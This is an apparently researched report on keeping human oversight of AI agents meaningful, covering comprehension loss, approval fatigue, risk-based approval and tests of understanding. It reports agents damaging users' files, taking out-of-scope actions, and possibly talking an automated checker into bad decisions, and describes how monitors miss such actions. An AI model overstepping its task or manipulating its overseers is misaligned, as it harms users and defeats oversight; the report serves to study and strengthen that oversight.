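Asking people how well they understand their work is easier than testing them, and it is somewhat informative. Participants who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their understanding of their handwritten and AI-assisted code the same. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study recognised that they understood less with the agent, but still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

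### Repairing and extending the work

Balepur and colleagues also gave their students 20 minutes to extend the game, for example by adding a reset button. This time, all the students had only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier did no worse than the others, and slightly better on average, because they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of that starting code, the agent users did worse.

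The unadjusted result, in which better code roughly made up for weaker understanding, is more useful to a manager who wants to know whether the team could handle the next change. The adjusted result is a more direct measure of understanding, but it is weaker evidence because the agent partly determined the quality of the starting code.

Some studies have found no loss of understanding. *The Comprehension Gap* cites an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 participants, in which comprehension was similar with and without AI. But participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to apply what they had done to new tasks. In another experiment, Qiao and colleagues gave 15 participants an AI assistant to help them work on existing code. The assistant improved their performance but did not change their comprehension. Experiments this small can miss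 fairly large differences, so they do not outweigh the losses found in larger ones, but they are a reason not to treat a loss as inevitable.

All of these experiments involved short tasks, and the two that measured people's understanding of their own code used AI models well behind the best ones of late 2026. None followed professionals who had overseen the same system for months.

### Evidence from outside programming

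Mahmoud describes Boolzen and colleagues' meta-analysis of generative AI in science, technology, engineering and mathematics education. On average, students who used AI did better on externally assessed tests, but the results varied enormously between studies. After the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the evidence favoured no overall effect. This fits the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's participants. Having an AI explain something and having it do the work are different treatments, and their effects can cancel out in an average.

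In three memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, people who offloaded part of a task onto a device did better at the task but worse on a surprise memory test afterwards. When people knew about the test in advance and still had to offload, the harm almost disappeared. Announcing a comprehension test might therefore be enough to protect understanding. But Shen and Tamkin's participants also knew that a quiz was coming, and the AI group still scored lower. They had been encouraged to work as fast as possible, which is closer to conditions in most workplaces.

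Evidence that skills erode over the long term, as Bainbridge feared, is thinner. Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who had written essays with ChatGPT remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 of the original 54 participants took part in that last session. Dahmani and Bohbot linked habitual GPS use to poorer spatial memory when people navigated without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer cohorts in an elite field practise in a different style from older ones, but says its tests do not establish AI as the cause.

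The four tests should transfer to other work more easily than the numbers. Any office can plant an error in a file and see who finds it. But the size of the loss among students building a small game is a poor guide to the loss among doctors or claims handlers, who differ from the students in how much they delegate and how often they still practise.

### What practitioners and laboratory staff say

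Experiments cannot show whether people at work really accept things they do not understand. Testimony can show that some do, but not how many.

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build coding agents. Most of them also use such agents every day. One had submitted more than 100,000 lines of code in six months without writing any of them. Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. A third said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt there was no choice but to keep going.

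Lyu and colleagues conclude that teams often take on comprehension debt knowingly, because the code works and the deadline is close. Ahmad analysed diaries in which students described the consequences of this debt. One student had accepted AI-written code that worked well at first, but struggled to understand even its simplest syntax when it needed changing.

Staff at AI companies have made similar remarks in public. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and warned that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven work. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said people had still been reading the code 1 to 1.5 model generations earlier, but now had little choice except to ask another copy of the model to read it.

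OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore", according to the news site Hvylya. His remark is about editing, and people can stop editing code and still read it.

These people know the work firsthand, but they were speaking informally, and their employer sells the tools they describe. Their remarks are good evidence that some researchers at a leading laboratory no longer read much of the code behind their work, but not that they have lost control of it. The head of a large research group never read most of its code either, but could ask the person who wrote it.

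### Is there a minimum level of understanding?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that there is a level of understanding below which oversight is empty. In *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, they call this level the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can do three things:

- check an output for more than whether it looks plausible
- rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure
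- recognise when to stop and escalate

Strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another, so someone who spots every error but cannot work out the causes is still below the threshold.

The threshold concerns what people are capable of, whereas automation bias concerns how they behave when they make a decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer can distrust every output and still be unable to diagnose a failure.

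Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly rather than fade. While everything runs normally, the AI makes up for whatever people no longer understand, and the shortfall appears only when something unusual happens. This explains well why organisations would discover the problem suddenly, but it does not show that people lose the ability to oversee the work suddenly, because a slow decline that nobody measured would be just as surprising.

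Nobody appears to have found the threshold. Lin and colleagues do not measure it and leave the empirical work to future research. Bodkin and colleagues note that the framework does not specify how to apply it to the most advanced AI. The experiments above compare average scores between groups, and none identifies a score below which people fail to regain control. To find one, researchers would have to test many people's understanding, expose them to a realistic failure, and see whether recovery drops sharply below some score.

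Probably no single level of understanding is adequate for all work. Lin and colleagues define the threshold separately for each field and role, and *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly defines adequate understanding relative to the person, the object and the purpose. An organisation can still set its own standard by starting from the harm it wants to prevent. If a faulty payment system could lose a serious amount of money in an hour, someone on duty should be able to find a planted fault and halt payments well within the hour. For hospitals, Lin and colleagues suggest asking clinicians to find errors inserted into patient charts, or to list the possible diagnoses without AI.

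Often the team as a whole must meet the standard, rather than each person in it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* treats collective understanding as the ability of people who know different things to find and combine the expertise they need. A document that contains the answer is not enough if nobody knows how to use it. A test of a team should therefore check whether its members know whom to ask, and whether anyone else can answer when that person is away.

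### Why agents are not compilers

One objection to these tests is that people may be able to safely ignore AI-written code, as programmers already ignore compiler output. Most of the tests would then measure an ability that nobody will need. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees argued that "AI will be the same thing" as compilers, saying that people distrusted the first compilers and checked the machine code, but most of them later stopped writing machine code at all.

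A compiler translates a program whose meaning is already fixed by the rules of the programming language. The same compiler version with the same settings normally produces the same machine code from the same program. If the compiled program doesn't work correctly, the cause is nearly always in code the programmer wrote and can read. Programmers can therefore explain, predict, check and repair their software without looking at the machine code.

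An agent starts from a request in ordinary language, which leaves many decisions open. Lyu and colleagues report that agents can turn half-formed requirements into large amounts of plausible code, committing developers to one interpretation before they have decided what they want. One interviewee got different scores from two runs of the same agent and could not tell whether the cause was chance or a design flaw. An agent's behaviour can also change when the provider updates the underlying model, even if the team has changed nothing.

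Randomness is the less important difference, because an agent that always gave the same answer to the same request would still have to choose between many programs that fit the request. Somebody would have to read the code or test it thoroughly to find out which one it chose.

The analogy could become more accurate over time. Some teams already store their specifications alongside the code and track changes to both. One interviewee expected to keep only the specifications, the tests and the supporting infrastructure, and to regenerate the code whenever necessary. If the specifications and tests covered everything that mattered, people could understand those and not read the code. But 18 of the 20 interviewees had no reliable signal of whether an agent's output was good. Tests were often incomplete or out of date, and they mostly checked whether the code worked, not whether it was secure or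 easy to maintain.

The compiler argument therefore holds for parts of a system whose required behaviour somebody can state completely and check, such as a function that sorts a list. It fails where the code is the only full record of what the agent decided. An office can likewise leave routine arithmetic unread, but someone should read a draft contract because it contains choices that were not in the instructions.

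### Is it fair to take the AI away?

Even people who agree that workers need to understand their work may object to testing them without AI, since AI will usually be available when something breaks. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees already hand faults back to an agent for repair, then test the result. In the accompanying survey of 80 practitioners, 54% rated this approach effective, the lowest share for any of the study's twelve practices.

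For everyday faults, having people make a repair with AI is the more realistic test. Testing them without AI makes sense when the organisation wants to know what would happen if AI were unavailable or unable to help. Balepur and colleagues mention outages and confidential work as cases where AI is unavailable. Six participants in *The Comprehension Gap* described cases where AI was unable to help. They got stuck in loops, pasting in one error message after another and never receiving working code.

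The AI's own work may also be in doubt. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues that confirming an AI's reliability requires a check that does not depend entirely on the systems being tested. If an agent writes faulty code and a copy of that agent diagnoses the fault, the copy may have the same blind spot.

Lin and colleagues think an independent test can allow tools. They don't expect developers to memorise syntax, or doctors to diagnose every patient unaided. A fair test could let people consult documentation and use a chatbot for syntax, but withhold the AI's diagnosis. They would have to work out what had gone wrong and decide whether to stop the system. An agent could then write the repair. A harder version would have the AI offer a plausible but wrong diagnosis, to see who notices.

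## Deciding which actions a person must approve

People who understand a system can prevent harm only if they can step in before it happens. The usual way to allow this is to have the agent stop and ask. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent by default asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

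Requiring a person to approve every risky action suits an agent that asks a few times an hour. When an agent makes hundreds of requests a day, many people stop reading them, so the rule can be less strict than it looks.

### Why people stop reading requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. Among the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits favorably, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

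Even a careful reading of an approval request often reveals little about what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that script. The study covers only cases where damage occurred, so it does not measure how often approval requests prevented damage.

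Refusing also takes more effort than approving with one click, because the person must then work out what the agent should do instead or do the step themselves. The person deciding is usually the one who wants the task finished. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people indicate whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach, which would at least make a refusal more useful.

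Many users avoid permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of active users of its command-line tool had written standing rules to allow shell commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August Anthropic began replacing most requests with an automated check by default.

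### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company later reported 97%. Approval rates this high are weak evidence of approval fatigue by themselves, although they are often taken as proof of it. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

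The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. They evidently don't approve everything they are asked to, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with as a matter of taste.

A planted fault is a better test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, without telling them what it was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

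The company was arguing for that automated check, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. Someone guarding their own customer database might do better. The decline over a session could also be partly due to a change in who remained, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Even so, a catch rate of one in seven is far too low to rely on, and the requests were the kind developers see every day.

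Reviewers of finished code may become more lenient too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

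Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, but they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. It could also explain why silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Rare faults and trusted machines

Psychologists have measured a similar problem in people who search images for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27%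 of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change. Professionals were no less affected than novices, so an organisation cannot expect to solve the problem by appointing experts. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that publication bias may have inflated the average effect.

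Some of these misses are slips. People answer quickly when they expect to find nothing, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that many misses disappear if people can correct their last answer. Others happen because attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider this the main cause, based on an experiment with 60 people.

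The percentages from scanning pictures do not apply directly to approving requests, because an approver reads words and can usually ask questions. But the direction of the effect is probably the same, since both tasks require repeated decisions and the right answer is nearly always the same. The decline among Anthropic's testers also resembles the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described in people watching a quiet display, though the testers had to respond each time.

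Automation bias adds to the difficulty when the machine suggests the answer. People follow wrong suggestions and also overlook problems that the system did not raise. Aviation Today (2000) described an experiment in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded far less often than those who had only the instruments. Professional pilots are also susceptible. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites error rates of around 55% in simulator studies where the information needed to catch the mistake was available.

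### Does accountability make people check?

Making people answer for the outcome may not make them check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in the 1990s with pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance.

When the researchers reanalyzed the results, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported an effect among people who saw themselves as accountable. But feeling accountable may not be what makes people check, because conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check.

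The result for imposed accountability is more relevant to someone designing an approval process, because an organisation can name a person as the approver but cannot directly make that person feel responsible. Asking people afterwards whether they checked is also unreliable, since some of the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied "remembered" seeing expected signals that had not been there.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

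Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents for long periods not only tires people but also wears down the abilities they need to oversee the agents, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also argue that current designs contribute to this. The interface shows whatever the agent produces, in the agent's terms, and rarely helps a person who has lost track of the work catch up.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next approval easier and less informed. This mechanism is plausible, but they have not measured it, and there is still little evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

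One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that people do adapt, in both good and bad ways. A third of respondents had become less careful, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

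Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations take attention to read and can be wrong, and that no interface prevents fatigue over a long shift. The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that regulations require oversight now. Their reply is convincing for agents as a whole, but an agent may still become so reliable at a particular kind of action that asking a person to approve it wastes attention.

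### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies that include having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, asking them what assumption an approval rests on, enforcing breaks, rotating staff, and keeping the approver separate from whoever benefits from approval. These remedies draw on research in other fields, but the paper includes no trials. The paper itself proposes two new measures: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's style becomes easier to skim as its overseer tires.

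Planting known faults has better support, at least in visual search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in one display out of ten. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a T and told them afterwards where it was. In another experiment, with two possible target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Planted faults may therefore help people notice only faults that resemble the planted ones.

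Airports already insert test cases into real work. Their screening systems project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and notify the screener of the test immediately after a detection. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

Slowing people down has a poor record. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets, and that showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not help. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but these also produced more false alarms. Disabling an approval button for five seconds is therefore unlikely to achieve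 much by itself.

Fewer approval requests do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task.

| How people gave permission | Requests per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
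|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| Approved what an automated check passed to them | 10 | 54% |
| Wrote rules in advance to allow, ask or never allow | 10.9 | 40% |

People who wrote rules chose "ask" in 114 of the 140 cases, which postponed most of the decisions. In this group, people approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead. The automated check passed all seven out-of-scope actions on to people in its group, but they blocked no more of them than people who saw every action.

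The session took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up. Some of the out-of-scope actions were also mild, such as phoning the airport or buying travel insurance for $12, and participants may have been happy to accept them. Still, anyone who cuts the number of approval requests should use the time saved to give people better evidence about the rest.

### Sorting actions by risk

The organisation should start by listing the kinds of action its agents can take and asking three questions about each. Can someone undo it? How many people or systems does it affect? What would a mistake cost? *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses similar questions to sort actions into those the system always blocks, those it allows automatically, and a remainder that goes to a person. An invented example for a company that uses agents for both coding and claims might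 look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code on a separate branch | Yes, from the saved version | One project | Low | Allow |
| Email a customer about a missing form | No | One customer | Low | Allow, up to a daily limit |
| Pay a large claim | Rarely | One account | High | Ask |
| Delete old customer records | Only if the backup works | Many customers | Very high | Ask |
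| Switch off the agent's activity log | Yes, but not the unrecorded period | All later work | Very high | Block |

An action counts as reversible only if someone would notice the mistake in time and could undo it. A backup that nobody has tried to restore is weak grounds for letting an agent delete records. The daily limit on emails exists because actions that are harmless individually can do harm in large numbers, and an agent could send 5,000 mistaken emails without triggering a rule that applies to each action separately.

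Even an action that looks ordinary may need a person's approval if it affects other people. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automated check for all his own coding, but goes back to approving each step when the agent reviews colleagues' pull requests on his behalf.

People should have to approve only the few actions that are hard to undo and seriously harmful if done wrong. Approving the plan first can help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as one decision that replaces step-by-step requests. Since an agent may depart from its plan, the irreversible steps still need separate approval.

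A person asked to approve an action needs evidence that does not come from the agent's own summary. For a deletion, the screen could show the number of records, a few of them chosen at random, who uses the data, and the date of the last successful backup test, all taken directly from the database and backup system. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated checker because an agent might talk the checker into a bad decision. Including those messages and the results of the agent's commands made the checker perform worse. A person can be persuaded too, so the agent's explanation should come after the independent evidence, if at all.

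Finally, the organisation should plant known faults among the requests and make sure that approving one has no real effect. One a day would give about 20 results a month. If a reviewer catches 10 of those 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%, so a month's results are enough to spot serious inattention but not to rank reviewers. The faults should vary, because reviewers may learn to recognise a single type. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed faults with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the scores to judge people's general performance.

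### What a day of approvals costs

Suppose an organisation's agents make 1,000 requests a day. At 20 seconds each, one person would need more than five and a half hours without breaks to answer them. If the person instead reads only the 20 riskiest, at six minutes each, the work takes two hours and each of those requests gets 18 times as long.

Sorting also makes dangerous requests more common among those the person sees. If one of a day's 1,000 requests is dangerous and the person reads only the top 20, with the dangerous one among them, it makes up 5% of what they read instead of 0.1%. The visual search experiments suggest that people would then be less likely to miss it.

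The drawback is that nobody reads the other 980 requests. If the ranking is right, mistakes among them will do little harm or be easy to reverse, but if it is wrong, a dangerous action goes ahead without anyone seeing it. The table below compares this approach with reading every request at the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers. It optimistically assumes that a person with six minutes catches 90% of the dangerous requests they read.

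| Scheme | Dangerous requests that reach the person | Caught, out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 quickly | 100% | 14 |
| Read the top 20, good ranking | 90% | 81 |
| Read the top 20, mediocre ranking | 50% | 45 |
| Read the top 20, ranking no better than chance | 2% | 2 |

On these assumptions, the second scheme catches more dangerous requests as long as the ranking puts at least 15% of them in the top 20. But if people reading quickly could catch 60%, as those who approved every action in Yan's short experiment did, the ranking would have to put at least two thirds in the top 20. In both cases, quickly reviewing every request catches more than relying on a useless ranking.

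Rankings are sometimes wrong. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools into categories of action by reading their descriptions. A rule against a category would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged to it. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11%, but could not help when the model was confidently wrong. An early version of Anthropic's checker let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

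These errors are hard to notice because the person never sees the request and so cannot refuse it. Testers should plant some faults before the ranking, to check whether they reach the top, and others after it, to check whether the person catches them. Reading a random sample of the 980 requests that didn't reach a person can reveal kinds of danger that nobody thought to plant.

It is safer to require approval for every action above a certain level of risk, and to make the agents wait when the person cannot keep up, than to set a fixed quota of 20 reviews a day. On a day with 35 requests to make large, irreversible payments, a person who read only the top 20 would release the other 15 unread.

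The sorting method should work in a claims office or a hospital as well as in software, because it depends on the consequences of an action rather than on the technology. The catch rates may not apply in those settings, since they come from coding sessions and simulated errands. An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting faults for a few weeks before switching to the new arrangement.

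## Testing understanding before work is accepted

Someone can approve every risky step an agent takes and still not understand the finished work. An organisation can test that person's understanding before the work goes into use. One such test, an explanation gate, blocks automated work until the person accepting it has explained how it works. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, built a gate for programmers and tested whether it helped them repair their own software later.

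### How the gate works

The gate was an add-on for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. It treated any single insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters as probably AI-written. It held that code back and opened a window that prompted the person to explain the code's causal logic, including how it handled state updates (changes to the information a program keeps while it runs). If people tried to get around the window by editing the file directly, the add-on undid the edit.

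A second AI model then scored the explanation from 1 to 5. An explanation that only described what a user would see, such as a course joining a list after a click, scored 1. One that named one relevant part of the code scored 2. To score 3, it had to explain cause and effect, for example that the program waits for the database to confirm an enrolment before showing it, so that the screen and the database agree. Explanations that also dealt with failures and limits scored 4 or 5.

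A score of 3 or more released the code. After a lower score, the person received two or three questions from the judge that hinted at what they had missed without giving the answer, and then tried again. The code came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sankaranarayanan chose models from different companies because a model may favour writing in its own style.

### The repair test

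The 78 participants were students or recent graduates of short coding courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the web framework they had to use. Sankaranarayanan randomly divided them into three groups of 26. One group worked by hand, one used AI without restrictions, and one used AI with the gate. Participants had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses.

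Everyone then lost access to AI, and Sankaranarayanan planted a fault in each person's program. The program no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the schedule and vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 12 automated tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
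| Average minutes spent building | 88 | 48 | 65 |
| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| Plausible range for the repair rate | 50–83% | 11–42% | 43–78% |

The two AI groups built programs of about the same quality, but 77% of the unrestricted group failed the repair, compared with 39% of the gate group. The study gives no margin of error for these rates, so the ranges in the table are calculated from the counts. Based on the same counts, the gate very probably helped these participants, but it could have cut their failure rate by anywhere from about 12 to 59 percentage points. The groups were also too small to show whether people who passed through the gate understood their programs as well as people who had written them by hand.

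The gate made building take 16 minutes longer on average, or about a third more time. Participants reached the gate 6.6 times each and needed 2.4 attempts each time, for 412 attempts in all. The median participant spent 14.2 minutes on explanations, or roughly two minutes per encounter. The group spent about 43 minutes of extra building time for each additional person who could make the repair, though given the uncertainty, the true figure could be anywhere from half an hour to two and a half hours. That is little time to spend on a payment system but a lot for a script that someone will use once.

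At first, 72% of participants called the gate annoying or an obstacle, but 64% of those who later made the repair said it was the only reason they knew where to look.

### Why the result may not carry over

That last figure also points to a weakness in the experiment. The gate's question was about how the code handled state updates, and the planted fault was in a state update. The study's example of an explanation worth 3 points describes almost exactly the safeguard that Sankaranarayanan later removed. Participants had therefore practiced explaining the part of the program that broke. The same question might have helped much less with a security hole or a wrong date calculation.

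It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from explaining. The gate group spent about twice as long as the unrestricted group thinking about their code, and the guiding questions amounted to a short tutorial. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption may also have contributed. A comparison group that had to reread the code for the same length of time would have helped separate these effects.

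Passing the gate did not guarantee understanding either. The add-on let people insert blocks of AI code only after they passed, yet ten of the 26 still could not make the repair. Most of the explanations the judge rejected merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code, but a determined user could ask another AI for a better one. The add-on recorded only the length of each explanation, not its text, so its logs cannot show who wrote it.

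The session lasted two hours, and participants repaired the code right after building it. Maintenance usually comes months later, often on code that several people have changed. Experienced programmers may also already understand what the gate requires them to explain, in which case it would only slow them down. Sankaranarayanan raises this possibility and has published the software and materials, but nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or tried the gate with professionals.

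*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the closest earlier test, is less encouraging. In it, 82 programming students worked with AI-written code in one of eight ways. One was to receive the code with an explanation. The other seven required students to do something with the code, such as answering questions about it, finding planted errors or retyping it. On later tasks without AI, none of the seven produced a statistically significant gain over receiving the code with an explanation.

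That experiment had about ten students per group, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. In the most successful technique, students had to work out what each step should do before they saw the code for it. They averaged 58.3 on the later tasks, compared with 31.5 for those who were just given the code. But when 42 other students tried a revised version, the advantage disappeared (55.0 against 57.6). Students' confidence matched their results slightly better with this technique, which could help people recognise what they don't understand.

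One of the seven techniques closely resembled the explanation gate, since an AI scored students' answers to questions about the code. However, it showed them the correct answer after three failed attempts, so they could continue without understanding the code. Sankaranarayanan's gate did not let people continue until they passed. The stronger result may be due to that difference or to the match between the question and the fault.

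### Making people think before they accept advice

Experiments outside programming have tested a similar idea called "cognitive forcing", which means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to request it.

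| How people received advice | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Advice with a forced pause or decision | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to think undid a little under half of the damage from bad advice. It made no difference to overall accuracy, which suggests that people did slightly worse when the advice was right. Forcing people to think therefore makes most sense where accepting a bad suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

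The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly. People who had to wait did so before they saw the advice, which gave them time to form a view of their own. They would have had less reason to do so once the advice had appeared. This may explain why waiting worked as well as deciding first, even though delays had done little for people searching images for rare targets.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs with AI, people who liked and trusted the system less were better at resisting its mistakes. An organisation that chooses between checks by staff preference may therefore choose the least effective one. When Buçinca and colleagues counted both the ingredient and its replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved performance only for people who enjoy mental effort.

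The kind of question may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some of the AI's work contained errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to say how the outcome would change if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions, but no group did reliably better than the group asked no questions. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

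Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions. Their results support this over asking "what if" questions, but not over asking no questions. In one adjusted analysis, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. Both experiments measured the decision people made at the time, not whether they could repair the work afterwards.

### Lighter checks at the same point

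The simplest test of understanding is a written explanation by the person submitting the work. Some open-source projects already rely on this. *You can contribute if you* (2026) examined 34 projects that allow AI contributions under conditions, and all 34 gave contributors' understanding as a reason for their rules. Several let AI write the code but require contributors to write the description and the replies to reviewers themselves. One project policy quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) tells people not to contribute if they cannot explain their changes without AI.

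A written account is quick and gives colleagues something to use later, but it proves little unless somebody checks it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) distinguishes a coherent account of how someone worked from a correct explanation of the result, and grades the explanation against the code. A programmer can describe clearly which approaches they tried and still be wrong about what the program does. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) considered passing tests and plausible explanations insufficient on their own.

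Quizzes test more specific knowledge. *PR Quiz*, by dkamm, is a free tool that generates questions from a pull request and can stop the reviewer from merging it until they pass. Some people use quizzes voluntarily. *man in the loop agent coding* describes a workshop at which the speaker, Geoffrey Litt, had an agent write a short quiz for him after it made changes. However, the questions can be trivial. In the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students who answered AI-written questions complained that some were about obvious lines, and one said the questions had taught "just little bits" of the code. Questions about why the code works as it does, or what would break if a part were missing, are harder to answer after only glancing at it.

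Unlike the other checks, writing down a prediction before running a change does not require anyone to judge an explanation, because the result shows whether the prediction was right. Lyu and colleagues found support for a related habit in a survey of people who build coding agents. Three quarters of respondents considered it effective to decide how to verify an agent's output before assigning the task.

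However, people can predict correctly from general knowledge, as Balepur and colleagues' students may have done. Prediction can also take a long time. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' revised version, students traced the code, predicted values and explained parts of it. This took 2.7 times as long as receiving the code and produced no significant gain in later performance.

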